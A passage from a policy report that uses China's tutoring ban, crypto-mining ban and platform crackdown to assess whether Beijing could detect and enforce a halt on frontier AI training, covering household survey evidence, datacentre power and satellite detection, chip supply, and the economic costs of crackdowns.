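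Much of the demand moved into ordinary schools, as the policy intended. Wei reports that the share of pupils in compulsory schooling who used after-class services at school rose from 29.0 per cent in 2019 to 38.7 per cent in 2022, then slipped to 35.6 per cent in 2023. By 2023, about a quarter of pupils were getting help with school subjects this way. Some senior high schools made the extra hours compulsory. Nguyen and Feng spoke to three recent graduates who thought that 70 to 80 per cent of their friends had attended such sessions. Their figure is a guess about an age group that the policy hardly touched, but a teacher in Suzhou gave a believable reason for it, which is that schools win praise when exam scores are high.

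Other families bought educational devices. Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026) reports that consumer sales of these devices grew from 25.2 billion yuan in 2020 to 51.2 billion in 2023. The industry study behind the figures concludes that family spending on education has not fallen but has moved from tutoring centres to the home.

Prices rose for parents who still wanted a human tutor. Aw (2024) reports in *High Stakes, High Cost* that Zoe Pan, a finance executive in Beijing, used to pay 300 yuan an hour for her son's lessons and now pays 450. Before the ban she could choose between group classes run by big brands and a wide range of tutors, but afterwards she had to rely on recommendations from other parents. Parents told Aw that a shortage of teachers and fear of discovery had pushed fees up. The official guide prices applied only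 to the few centres that remained legal.

Pan's experience probably overstates the average increase. The Peking University survey reports average spending on academic tutoring across all pupils and the share of pupils who took it. Dividing the first by the second gives a rough annual cost per tutored child of about 10,100 yuan just before the ban, 8,700 in the first year after it and 11,900 in the second. That is a 17 per cent rise over two years, and part of it may be because the families who stayed in the market were richer. Alternatively, families who faced Pan's prices may have bought fewer hours, so that spending rose less than prices.

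### What the household surveys found

Wei's 2024 study uses the Peking University survey, which has covered families in 29 provinces every two years since 2017. Because of the pandemic, interviewers for the 2021 round reached one group of households in July to September 2021 and the other in June to September 2022. Each group described the previous school year, so Wei had data on families from just before and just after the ban. Wei matched similar households from the two groups, and also used a difference-in-differences model that drew on all the rounds and followed the same pupils over time.

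Participation in academic tutoring fell by 8.1 percentage points in the matched comparison and by 6.2 points in the model. Participation in arts, sports and other non-academic classes hardly changed. The ban is a better explanation for the fall than the 2022 lockdowns, which should have reduced participation in non-academic classes too.

The survey also shows that academic tutoring fell sharply before the ban, from 38 per cent of pupils in the raw sample in 2017 to 24 per cent in 2019. It was still at 24 per cent in summer 2021. Either the milder rules of 2018 achieved more than their critics allow, or something else was already reducing demand. Crediting the 2021 ban with the whole decline since 2017 would overstate its effect by roughly a factor of two.

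Liu and colleagues ran their own online survey in October 2023 and asked mothers to recall each year since 2019. They then measured how strictly each city enforced the policy by counting official documents and news articles that mentioned undercover visits, blacklists, inspections, violations or public disclosures. In simplified form, they estimated

tutoring = β × (enforcement in the city that year) + child effect + year effect + controls + error

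where β shows how much more tutoring children had where enforcement was stricter. Compared with the least strict cities, participation was 2 to 6.6 points higher in the others. The effect peaked at a fairly high level of enforcement and fell to about 3 points in the strictest cities, perhaps because tutors there had become hard to find. Parents in stricter cities also spent 0.11 to 0.34 hours more a week helping with schoolwork.

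A third study, *The Impact of the “Double Reduction” Policy on the Participation and Expenditure* (Pang, Xue and Xiao, 2025), compared pilot cities such as Beijing and Guangzhou with other cities, before the policy and in 2022, and found that academic tutoring fell more in the pilot cities.

| | Wei | Liu and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 22,000 to 40,000 households a round, interviewed at home, 2017–2023 | 10,120 mothers, online, recalling 2019–2023 | 62,956 observations of pupils in compulsory schooling |
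| Comparison | Before and after the ban | Strict and lax cities | Pilot and other cities |
| Participation | Academic tutoring down 6 to 8 points | All tutoring up 2 to 6.6 points | Academic tutoring down |
| Who changed | Significant fall only in the second-richest fifth | Increase in all but the poorest quarter | Significant fall for low- and middle-status families only |

Liu and colleagues also report that spending rose by 18 to 62 per cent in the stricter cities, but this adds less than it seems to. The regression covers every child, including those with no tutoring and therefore no spending, and it uses the logarithm of spending. When a child goes from nothing to a typical bill of about 10,000 yuan, the logarithm jumps by roughly 9. A rise of 6.6 points in participation is then enough to produce

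0.066 × 9.2 ≈ 0.61

which is almost exactly the 62 per cent. The same arithmetic reproduces Wei's estimates of the fall in spending. Both results mostly restate how many children took lessons, and they say little about what tutored families paid.

### Why the surveys disagree

The two surveys differ most in their estimates of how common tutoring is. Among children of the mothers in Liu and colleagues' sample, participation rose from 41 per cent in 2021 to 53 per cent in 2022 and 66 per cent in 2023. In Wei's raw 2023 sample, about 14 per cent of pupils had academic tutoring and about 14 per cent had non-academic classes, so at most about 28 per cent had either.

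Part of the gap arises because Liu and colleagues count music and sports lessons as tutoring. A 2022 Beijing Normal University survey of 3,564 schools, which Wei cites, found 16.5 per cent of pupils in academic tutoring and 36.7 per cent in other classes. Those add up to 53 per cent, the same as the mothers' figure for that year, though many children must have done both. But definitions can't explain why the estimated effects have opposite signs, because when Liu and colleagues separated the two kinds of lesson, the increase was about twice as large for academic tutoring.

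The difference in who answered probably matters more. The mothers were members of a commercial survey platform that over-represents Guangdong, Beijing and Shanghai. Liu and colleagues used quotas and weights to correct for this, yet 37 per cent of the mothers had a degree, against about 13 per cent in a national panel of city families. That panel is imperfect too, as its incomes run well below the official figures. Mothers who choose to fill in a long questionnaire on double reduction and their family's education decisions may also care more about tutoring than most. Wei's interviewers visited homes chosen at random, and more than a third of the households in the 2023 round were rural.

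If the mothers were mainly better-off city people, the two studies disagree less, because Wei found no significant fall among the richest fifth of families either. But they still disagree, since Wei found no increase in that group.

The two surveys also cover different periods. Wei's last round describes the school year 2022–23, which began under lockdown, while the mothers also reported on the summer and early autumn of 2023, after China had reopened. Answers in both surveys may be inaccurate. Families may not admit to a visiting interviewer that they pay for illegal lessons, which would exaggerate the fall Wei found. Mothers asked in 2023 about 2019 may have forgotten some lessons, which would exaggerate the rise in the other survey.

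Illegal tutoring could itself raise Liu and colleagues' enforcement index, because where it spreads, inspectors have more violations to find and newspapers have more to report. The cities had followed parallel trends before the ban, but that doesn't rule out such feedback afterwards. When the researchers measured enforcement using only official policy documents, the rise in participation shrank to 0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They consider that measure too coarse because it stays fixed after 2021. The result for one-to-one lessons held up better, as these were about 3 points more common among tutored children in cities whose documents mentioned monitoring.

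Wei's survey is the better guide to the national average because it used a random sample and included interviews from before the ban. The mothers' survey is more useful for showing how anxious urban parents reacted to strict enforcement. Pang and colleagues agree with Wei on the direction of the effect but can't say much about its size, because the cities they used for comparison were carrying out the ban too. Wuxi, for example, was not a pilot city but reported closing 99 per cent of its centres, compared with just over 80 per cent in Beijing.

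In the mothers' survey, the share of tutored children who went to an institution stayed between 83 and 87 per cent in every year, before and after the ban. The researchers also found little reduction in the number of tutoring institutions on a popular Chinese map service up to 2022. Some of these would be arts and sports schools, and others were probably among the thousands that had officially switched to another line of business.

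### Going after individual tutors

The authorities could close a company with one decision, but home tutors had no licence to withdraw, so enforcement against them depended on searches and tip-offs. In the first year the authorities dealt with more than 2,200 cases of disguised tutoring, and during one winter holiday they caught 1,042 people giving lessons one-to-one or in similar ways, according to Xinmin Evening News. In a 2023 notice, the education ministry and the China Consumers Association conceded that disguised tutoring in some places kept changing form, was expensive and escaped supervision.

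New penalty rules that took effect on 15 October 2023 cover "any individual or organization" (Cheng 2023, *New regulation turns focus to off-campus training bodies*), so officials no longer needed to show that a tutor was running a company. Anyone who runs an unlicensed institution must refund the fees and pay a fine on the same scale as the one companies had faced. A person who teaches school subjects privately under another label faces a warning or, in the most serious cases, a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. Dong Shengzu, a member of the national expert committee for supervising tutoring, told Xinmin Evening News that the main targets were unapproved centres and disguised lessons, including those given by video call or livestream.

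A rough calculation suggests how little a home tutor has to fear. Take the 150 million school-age children used earlier, of whom 13.5 per cent had academic tutoring in 2023, about a tenth of them one-to-one. That makes some 2 million children. If each tutor taught ten of them, there would be 200,000 tutors, and catching 1,042 in a holiday would mean finding about one in 200. Even at the maximum fine, the expected penalty is

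100,000 yuan ÷ 200 = 500 yuan

or little more than the price of one hour with a tutor like Pan's. The number of pupils per tutor is a guess, and some one-to-one lessons are legal, but the answer would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

Schoolteachers who tutor risk more than university students do, because they can lose their posts. Nguyen and Feng cite Radio Free Asia reports of teachers who had pushed their own students into paid lessons, and most of these teachers lost their posts or at least had to repay the fees. A student whose mother teaches in a primary school told Nguyen and Feng that fewer teachers would now take the risk. Pan told Aw that many university students in Beijing had started giving one-to-one lessons, which she thought were almost impossible for the authorities to detect. So enforcement probably drove out some of the more experienced tutors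 first and raised the price of those who remained.

Local officials also grew less vigilant after taking the policy very seriously at first, according to Liu and colleagues. In January 2024, the education ministry called for vigorous enforcement again.

### Who stopped and who paid

Before the ban, Cao interviewed 23 students, parents and teachers in Jiangsu province for *China's education crossroads*. Every urban student in the study had weekly tutoring, but affluent families bought one-to-one lessons while others made do with group classes. Group classes are cheaper per child, but they need a room, a timetable and some publicity, which made them the easiest tutoring for inspectors to find. The ban therefore fell hardest on the tutoring that less wealthy families used.

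The surveys fit this account fairly well. In Wei's 2024 study, only families between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income cut academic tutoring significantly. The richest fifth did not, and poorer families had less tutoring to cut. In Wei's 2025 analysis, which ranks families by consumption, the middle fifth also cut it significantly. By 2023 the top quarter of families spent six times as much on academic tutoring as the bottom quarter. Pang and colleagues also found no significant fall among high-status families, but only 2,616 of their observations came from high-income homes, so they could easily have missed one.

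The middle-income families who stopped using tutors may have been glad to, since many of their neighbours stopped at the same time. But the ban could not completely free them from the competition, because the richest families kept their tutors.

A tutoring ban that reduces tutoring mainly among middle-income households still saves many families money and free evenings. An AI halt that deterred everyone except the richest developers would fail, because they are the ones who build frontier models. These developers would be much easier to find than private tutors, but if rivals abroad kept building, they would be as unwilling to stop as parents were to give up tutoring.

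Liu and colleagues found that the poorest quarter of families did not buy more tutoring where enforcement was stricter, but parents spent about half an hour more a week on schoolwork. Their children's class ranking still fell by about 1.2 points, on a measure that averages just over 70. Mothers whose husbands earned least were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force, which the researchers interpret as saving for lessons they could not yet afford. These figures share the weaknesses of the enforcement index, and the mothers reported the rankings themselves.

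Other parents could not make up the difference at all. Tan Biao, whose 15-year-old son lives in rural northern Guangdong, told Zuo and He (*China's education reforms were meant to lower costs*) that she had no way to find a tutor and could not have paid for one. She works for a trading company in Guangzhou and rarely sees her children, so she cannot help with their homework either.

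## What the state must be able to see: mines, tutors and AI training

Since October 2023, Chinese officials have been able to penalize both tutoring chains and students who teach algebra in a family's home. They closed the chains but rarely find the students. Chains are more visible, meaning the authorities can more easily tell that tutoring is taking place, where, and who is doing it. The argument for a Chinese AI halt also depends on visibility, because one of its premises is that Beijing could see frontier AI work well enough to know whether it had stopped.

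Five questions settle most of how visible an activity is.

1. How large a physical trace does it leave in buildings, equipment, heat or electricity?
2. How many sites and people take part?
3. Does it need inputs that the state controls?
4. Who gains by staying silent about it?
5. Can an inspector who finds it tell the banned work from work that is still legal?

A bad answer to one question can make good answers to the rest of little use. For example, a building full of AI chips is easy to find, but inspectors learn little from finding it if they can't tell what the chips are computing.

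| | Bitcoin mining | School tutoring | A large AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trace | Heavy electricity use at large mines, slight for a single machine | Classrooms and advertising for companies, almost none for a home tutor | Around 200 MW for one large cluster, with cooling plant that shows up in satellite images |
| Sites and people | Anything from one machine in an office to an industrial park | 124,000 registered centres before the ban, and an unknown number of home tutors | Probably fewer than ten organisations in China that could run one |
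| Inputs the state controls | Grid electricity, but not the output of small off-grid dams | Licences and prepaid fees for companies, nothing for home tutors | Grid electricity, building permits and most of the supply of Chinese chips |
| Who gains by silence | Miners, sellers of spare power, local governments | Tutors and the parents who hire them | The developer, its staff and the city that hosts the site |
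| Telling banned from legal work | Easy, because the machines can do nothing else | Hard when lessons go by another name | Hard, because the same chips also serve users |

### What a single machine or tutor leaves behind

An activity can leave a tiny physical trace and still be easy to find. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) reports that Jiangsu province identified some 4,500 internet addresses linked to illegal mining. Together the miners used 260,000 kWh a day, about 0.01 per cent of the province's demand. Spread over the addresses, that is

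260,000 kWh ÷ 4,500 ÷ 24 hours ≈ 2.4 kW

each, or roughly one mining machine. Nobody could have picked out so little from Jiangsu's total electricity use. But miners have to keep in contact with a mining pool, so investigators could follow the connection to a location and from there to an account with an electricity company. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions. Neighbouring Zhejiang, looking for miners who used public resources, found 184 suspect addresses and seized machines in raids.

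This method misses anyone who hides behind a proxy server, so the people it caught were probably careless. It has no close equivalent for AI, because a training run needs no outside connection once the developer has copied its data and code onto a cluster.

Home tutoring leaves even less evidence than a single mining machine, and the few people who know about each lesson all want it to continue.

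The number of people counts because any of them might talk. If each of *n* people who know about a banned activity reports it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that nobody reports it is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1 per cent, a lesson known to a tutor and two parents stays secret 97 per cent of the time, but a project known to 300 people stays secret only about 5 per cent of the time. A large training run may well involve that many people, counting the developer's engineers, the data centre's staff and the firms that supply chips and power. But the formula assumes that people decide independently whether to reveal the secret, and they don't if they all answer to someone who wants it kept.

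### The mine in Fuzhou

Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou, was expelled in 2021, and his case became a warning to other officials. Silicon UK's *China Ex-Official Publicly Shamed Over Crypto Corruption* relays state television's account that he protected a company called Jiumu Group Genesis Technology, which ran 160,000 mining machines and used a tenth of the city's electricity from 2017 to 2020. A typical machine of those years drew about 1.4 kW, so running all of them at once would have needed more than 200 MW.

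No one can hide a load like that from the company that supplies it, so Xiao falsified the records. He had government departments invent statistics and move Jiumu's consumption into other categories, and he passed the firm off as a big-data and cloud-computing business. When officials from elsewhere came to inspect, he told Jiumu to "put up a performance". He also held it up as a model of the local digital economy (Shen, 2023, *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*). A court sentenced him to life in prison for abusing his power and taking about 125 million yuan in bribes.

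State television and the court both had reason to make him look as bad as possible. Still, the case shows that many people in a city government can know about an activity without the information going any further. It can't show that a mine of this size would have survived a determined search, because nearly all of this happened before the national ban, when Beijing was not looking hard for mines.

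The mining revival suggests that local officials still overlook mines they know about. Chinese mines now draw perhaps 2 to 3.5 GW, and the people best placed to report them sell them that power. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper 2025) quotes an anonymous industry source who said that the central government initiated the December 2025 inspections. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but if the source is right, officials in Xinjiang probably knew where many of the mines were and did little until Beijing ordered inspections.

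Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on crypto mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hash rate rose from about 5 EH/s in March to about 6 in June. Philpot's explanation is that the state itself does most of the mining there and aims its crackdown at private miners who draw on the residential grid. Better detection would likewise not help if a Chinese ministry or the army wanted an exemption from an AI halt.

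A city that had given land and subsidies to an AI data centre would be in much the same position as Fuzhou. Beijing could best protect itself by using information that does not pass through the city government, such as chip makers' sales records, satellite images or reports from the developer's competitors.

### The power demand of a large cluster

Because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, developers usually put them close together. The electricity that such a cluster needs is

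demand = chips × power per chip × overhead

Power per chip includes the chip's share of the processors, memory and network equipment around it. Overhead is a multiplier that accounts for cooling and for losses in the power supply.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910B chips are running there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group's public database, puts the power of the computers at 170 MW, or about 1.5 kW per chip. If the overhead is 1.25, a reasonable assumption for a new site in a cool region, the campus needs

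113,000 × 1.5 kW × 1.25 ≈ 212 MW

It would draw 186 MW with an overhead factor of 1.1, or 237 MW with a factor of 1.4. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The same ranking puts the world's largest tracked AI site, which Anthropic and Amazon run in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW before overhead.

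Nobody outside Huawei has measured any of this. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat they could remove, and inferred that the computers in four finished buildings could use 286 MW. Epoch AI's lower figure covers the three buildings that are running and allows for empty racks. The chip count is based partly on the same power estimate, so neither figure is an independent check on the other. The researchers estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use for comparison, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

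Still, outsiders learned a good deal from images that anyone can buy. These showed Huawei clearing the land in October 2023, about twenty months before the first building began operating. Later images showed vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears over the fans, which appear when the blades are turning. Cottier and Bye concluded that a neighbouring zone of almost identical buildings was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips because it had far fewer cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) notes that snow lay in the fan holes of some chillers at an Alibaba site in Hebei province one December. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted it.

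Huawei built Horinger openly, and work there began with an official ceremony, so finding it is little evidence that anyone could find a site whose owner wanted to hide it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covers 86 sites with 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest is probably in plain view, but satellite images help only when somebody knows which ones to examine.

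*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that a large site would be difficult to hide because it gives off distinctive heat and needs large transmission lines, which are unlikely to run underground. If its power use looks abnormally high, domestic authorities or treaty inspectors can visit. The argument is more convincing when applied to monitoring by Chinese authorities than by foreign ones. Beijing can demand the grid companies' records and send someone the same day, while a foreign government has to rely on what it can see from above or what Beijing chooses to hand over. The proposal suggests sharing electricity data because it is usually less sensitive than other intelligence.

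### Who could run one

Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is Huawei's campus at Wuhu, and the other is a site at Bayin Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia that belongs to VNET, a data-centre operator. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei uses about as much electricity as Horinger but has about 40 per cent of its computing power.

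Chip supply roughly limits how many clusters like Horinger China can have. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, enough for fewer than nine such clusters even if they had been used for nothing else. Later sales and chips from other makers raise that limit, but many chips go to smaller buyers, which lowers the actual number. Nobody seems to have published a count, but fewer than ten organisations in China could probably run a cluster of this size today. More could rent part of one, since Horinger probably serves many kinds of customer. Even so, officials would start with a one-page list, whereas the education ministry started with 124,000 tutoring centres.

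The state also has some control over the supply of chips. SemiAnalysis (2025) reports that all of Huawei's high-volume production as of 2025 came from a single Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, and estimates Huawei's output of Ascend chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Beijing has also told leading technology companies, including Alibaba, to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to Quartz (2026). Sales records would show who first bought the domestic chips but not where every chip ended up, and they would omit chips that entered the country through middlemen.

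*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that regulators track chips rather than buildings. A country may have hundreds or thousands of data centres that use more than 5 MW, and some of them run classified government networks that no one wants inspectors to enter. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI, though that figure is probably now out of date. In 2023 China had 633 large and very large data centres but only 60 "intelligent computing centres", the Chinese term for sites built for AI, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). A 5 MW limit would also miss a fair amount of computing, since a site just under it could run about 2,700 chips at Horinger's rate of power use.

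### Work that looks like something else

A cluster's electricity use reveals its size but not its purpose. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch AI's projection for a new building at Horinger, 135 MW for about 76,000 of these chips, implies 1.8 kW each. With the same overhead as before, DeepSeek's cluster would need

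160,000 × 1.8 kW × 1.25 = 360 MW

That is far more than Horinger uses now. But DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference (running finished models to answer users) and currently has no plans to train models on them. If a halt allowed existing chatbots to keep running, the whole cluster would be legal. Satellite images would look the same if DeepSeek used the chips for training instead.

Reinforcement learning further blurs the line between training a model and running it for users. After the first long training run on text, developers improve a model by having it attempt problems, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model towards those that scored well. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is the same operation as answering users. The attempts don't depend on one another, so they can be produced on machines in different buildings, including the machines that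 serve the public. An inspector would have to find out whether the scores were being used to change the model, which requires access to the developer's software.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, specialised set of examples, such as a hospital's records. It can need as little as one server, and Beijing wants companies across the economy to do it. Banning it would disrupt the everyday uses of AI that the leadership most wants, but an order that allowed it would have to distinguish adapting a model from making it more capable. The tutoring rules had a similar difficulty with "thinking training", although an inspector could at least sit in on a class and hear whether the tutor was teaching mathematics.

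Small experiments are even harder to notice. Researchers test a new idea on small models before spending money on a large one, and 1,000 chips need only about 1.9 MW. A new algorithm may leave no trace beyond some code and the people who understand it.

Those small projects also make large runs less visible over time. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 three years later, running for the same number of weeks, and its cluster would need about 23 MW instead of 190. The rate is hypothetical, but any steady improvement has the same effect. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore have to fall every year to keep stopping the same models, and a lower limit would cover many more sites doing ordinary work.

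Developers who want to match the best models face the opposite trend. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so keeping up takes ever larger and more conspicuous buildings. The work a halt targets will become easier to see if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from leading or catching up, but harder to see if the aim is to keep anyone from reaching some dangerous level of ability.

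### What inspectors would have to look at

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out ways to check a site from the inside, some of them borrowed from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear plants, and AI inspectors could similarly make sure that a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Cameras could show whether anyone moved or tampered with the chips, and the records of firms that sell cooling and other specialised equipment could point to undeclared sites. These checks establish where the chips are, but finding out what they compute requires monitoring on the chips themselves or in equipment beside them.

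The same work treats decentralised training, which spreads one run over many smaller clusters, as a growing problem. If developers could train powerful models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, monitoring focused on AI chips would fail. Large runs are still easier on a concentrated cluster, but a government that relied on this would be assuming that decentralised training will improve slowly, and it could hardly observe the research.

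Beijing would need less equipment than a treaty body, because its officials can enter a company, read its records of what each machine ran, and question the engineers. They would still need specialists who understood the answers, and many of those specialists work for the developers. After a year of investigating Didi, the regulator was still complaining of feigned compliance. The registration already required for public AI services would not reveal a training run in progress, since it covers models being prepared for release.

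Competitors might be the best informants. A developer that stopped training would have a strong reason to report one that hadn't, just as merchants and rival platforms had reason to report Alibaba. There are so few large developers that each has a fair idea of whom the others are hiring and which chips they are buying, and a sudden improvement in a rival's public model would reveal that it was still training. If the rival kept the new model for internal use, its competitors would have only its hiring and chip purchases as evidence.

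## What the crackdowns cost

Beijing might detect a forbidden training run and still decide that stopping it would cost too much. The three crackdowns give some idea of those costs. Economists have measured the tutoring ban's effect on jobs and firms, and several teams have measured what happened to the platforms' share prices and to investment around them, but almost nobody has tried to estimate the cost of the mining ban.

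### Tutoring: jobs, firms and tax

Huang and colleagues measured the effect on jobs with the same comparison of cities that they used for company closures, this time drawing on online job advertisements from 2016 to 2021. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Biting the hand that teaches*, the journal version of the study, report that within four months job advertisements by tutoring-related firms fell by 89 per cent, registrations of new firms halved and dissolutions tripled. From the comparison between cities, they estimate that each additional 10,000 children meant 50 fewer education-related openings a month. Scaled up to China's roughly 150 million school-age children, the loss over four months is

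50 × 15,000 × 4 = 3 million openings

This matches the researchers' own total of more than 3 million, which they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

The total is probably near the top of the plausible range. In the study, 10,000 children are about 2 per cent of a city's children, and 50 openings are about 2.2 per cent of its education-related openings. Scaling up to all the children would remove 110 per cent of the openings in an average month. The industry had grown quickly, so a month in 2021 may have had more openings than average. But if the 89 per cent fall applied to that average, the loss would be about 2.4 million.

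The 3 million figure is also based on job advertisements. The journal abstract calls these "job losses", but the researchers' shorter summary more accurately calls them openings. Tutoring companies hired constantly, and many of the vacancies would have gone to tutors leaving a competitor. Some might have gone unfilled. The journalist Sun reported that education and tutoring had more openings per applicant than any other industry in the third quarter of 2021, because jobseekers were staying away.

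Dismissals are harder to count. New Oriental dismissed 60,000 people, and its competitor Gaotu reportedly cut more than 10,000 in early August 2021. The industry had employed more than 10 million people, according to Cai's *Dreams die young for China's private tutors*. That figure must include many part-timers and teachers of other subjects, because the Peking University survey implies that families spent about 364 billion yuan on academic tutoring in the year before the ban (24 per cent of 150 million children, at 10,100 yuan each). That is only 36,000 yuan per worker before rent.

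The state lost very little revenue from the tutoring ban. Huang and colleagues estimate that it lost at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax, China's main sales tax, over 18 months. That is about 7.3 billion yuan a year, or 2 per cent of what families had been spending on academic lessons. General government revenue in 2021 was about 30 trillion yuan, so the treasury lost roughly one yuan in every 4,000. The estimate leaves out corporate tax, income tax and social insurance contributions, but even a loss several times larger would be small. The state collected 18.2 billion yuan from the fine on Alibaba alone.

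Huang and colleagues also found that job openings and new registrations stayed low through 2022. The evidence is better for registrations, because the national job-advertisement series they show ends in 2021. Including arts and sports schools, which also shrank, roughly doubles the estimated effect on the sector.

Shareholders lost money fastest. The tutoring companies New Oriental, TAL and Gaotu had lost more than 109 billion yuan ($17 billion) in market value by 23 July 2021, the day before the government published its tutoring policy, according to Sixth Tone.

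### Platforms: market value and jobs

The usual estimate of the platforms' losses in market value is more than $1 trillion. The figure comes from the financial data company Refinitiv and appeared in *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (Inquirer Business, July 2023). According to Asia Financial, it combines the losses of Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com, whose shares had dropped by between 40 and 71 per cent. Fortune (2022) gives a smaller loss over a shorter period, with the platform companies among China's 100 largest firms falling in market value from over $2 trillion in 2020 to under $1.5 trillion in 2021.

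Each figure is the difference between an earlier and a later value, so neither isolates the crackdown's effect. Jiang, writing in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, also blamed slower economic growth and the government's shift towards "hard tech" such as semiconductors.

An event study comes closer to isolating the effect. It takes a share's return over a few days around an announcement and subtracts the return expected from the market's movement. If the market fell by 2 per cent and Alibaba by 10, and the two normally moved one for one, the abnormal return would be −8 per cent. *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025) found abnormal returns of about −8 to −18 per cent in Hong Kong and New York when the market regulator announced its investigation in December 2020. When the regulator fined Alibaba in April 2021, the shares rose by up to 7 per cent in Hong Kong and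 9 per cent in New York because investors had feared something worse.

Khoo and colleagues calculate that the $2.78 billion fine was 4.2 per cent of the value Alibaba lost around the two announcements, or 1.8 per cent of the loss over the whole investigation. The loss was therefore

$2.78 billion ÷ 0.042 ≈ $66 billion

on the short measure and about $154 billion on the long one. That is between 6 and 14 per cent of the $1.1 trillion. Most of the rest must come from other measures, including those against Ant and the other four companies, and from causes unrelated to regulation. The method also has a blind spot. If the crackdown dragged down the whole market, the part of Alibaba's fall that followed the market would not count.

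A fine of 4 per cent of sales is a weak deterrent by itself, but Alibaba's shareholders lost 24 to 55 times the fine, and the threat of such losses is a far stronger reason to obey. That threat works best on companies with publicly traded shares, though, and would affect a privately held AI laboratory only when it next tried to raise money.

Estimates of job losses at the platforms conflict. TechNode (2022) used news reports and company statements to count at least 72,779 layoffs at major tech companies between July 2021 and early April 2022. Its list also covers tutoring companies, and it reports more than 50,000 dismissals at New Oriental and Gaotu, so the platforms may account for only a minority of the layoffs.

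The CAC, which had helped run the crackdown, reported that a dozen internet companies cut 216,800 workers and hired 295,900 between July 2021 and mid-March 2022, a net gain of 79,100 (Caixin, 2022). Both this count and the other could be right, because the other leaves out hiring.

Annual reports avoid this problem because they give the number of staff at the end of each year. In 2022, staff numbers fell by around 4 to 10 per cent at six of the ten largest tech companies, according to Caixin's *Charts of the Day* (2023). Alibaba cut some 20,000 jobs, Meituan 10,000, and Tencent and Baidu more than 4,000 each, according to Jiang's *China's Big Tech slashed jobs by the thousands in 2022*, which draws on the companies' accounts. These cuts came more than a year after the harshest measures, during a year of lockdowns, and the industry kept most of its staff.

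### Investment and start-ups

Officials had said that curbing the giants would make room for smaller competitors. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, tests this claim with data on venture investment and new companies from the year before and the year after February 2021, when the market regulator issued its antitrust guidelines for platforms. It compares 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com had a large presence with 127 in which they did not. Relative to the other industries, those with a large platform presence saw monthly investments fall by 22.66 per cent and the number of new firms fall by 17.37 per cent. The drop in investment was largest in early-stage funding, which pays for untested ideas.

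The researchers attribute the fall to founders' uncertainty about which business models regulators would still accept once a company grew. New firms in the affected industries also became less likely to resemble the large platforms. The platforms themselves invested less freely. *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, an earlier draft by Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), reports that ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department in January 2022, a month after Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17 to 2.3 per cent.

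Some of the measured effect probably comes from government decisions other than the guidelines. The draft lists education services among the 41 affected industries, because Tencent ran an online classroom, but the tutoring ban came halfway through the year after the guidelines. The draft also lists game developers, and in 2021 the government stopped licensing new games for a time.

A relative fall can also appear when total investment has not changed. Suppose two industries each receive 100 investments a month, and investors then move ten from the first to the second. The first now has 90 and the second 110, so the method shows a relative fall of about 18 per cent. The draft partly avoids this problem by leaving out industries that the state consistently supported, but redirected money was most likely to go to those industries. A Leiden University lecturer, writing for DigiChina, a Stanford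 project on Chinese technology policy, points out that venture investment in China's tech industries reached record highs in 2021, and that robotics, semiconductors and biotechnology were nearly or completely unaffected.

The platform campaign probably reduced investment in consumer internet businesses without reducing technology investment overall, at least in its first year. Its effect on innovation is less clear, because these studies count investments and companies but don't measure what the missing start-ups would have invented.

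The damage spread to businesses the rules did not target, which is the more worrying result for an AI halt. Investors avoided start-ups in markets close to the platforms', and arts schools shrank along with mathematics schools. An order against large training runs could likewise deter investors from funding the factory and hospital software that Beijing wants, especially if the order were vague about what it covered.

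### Mining

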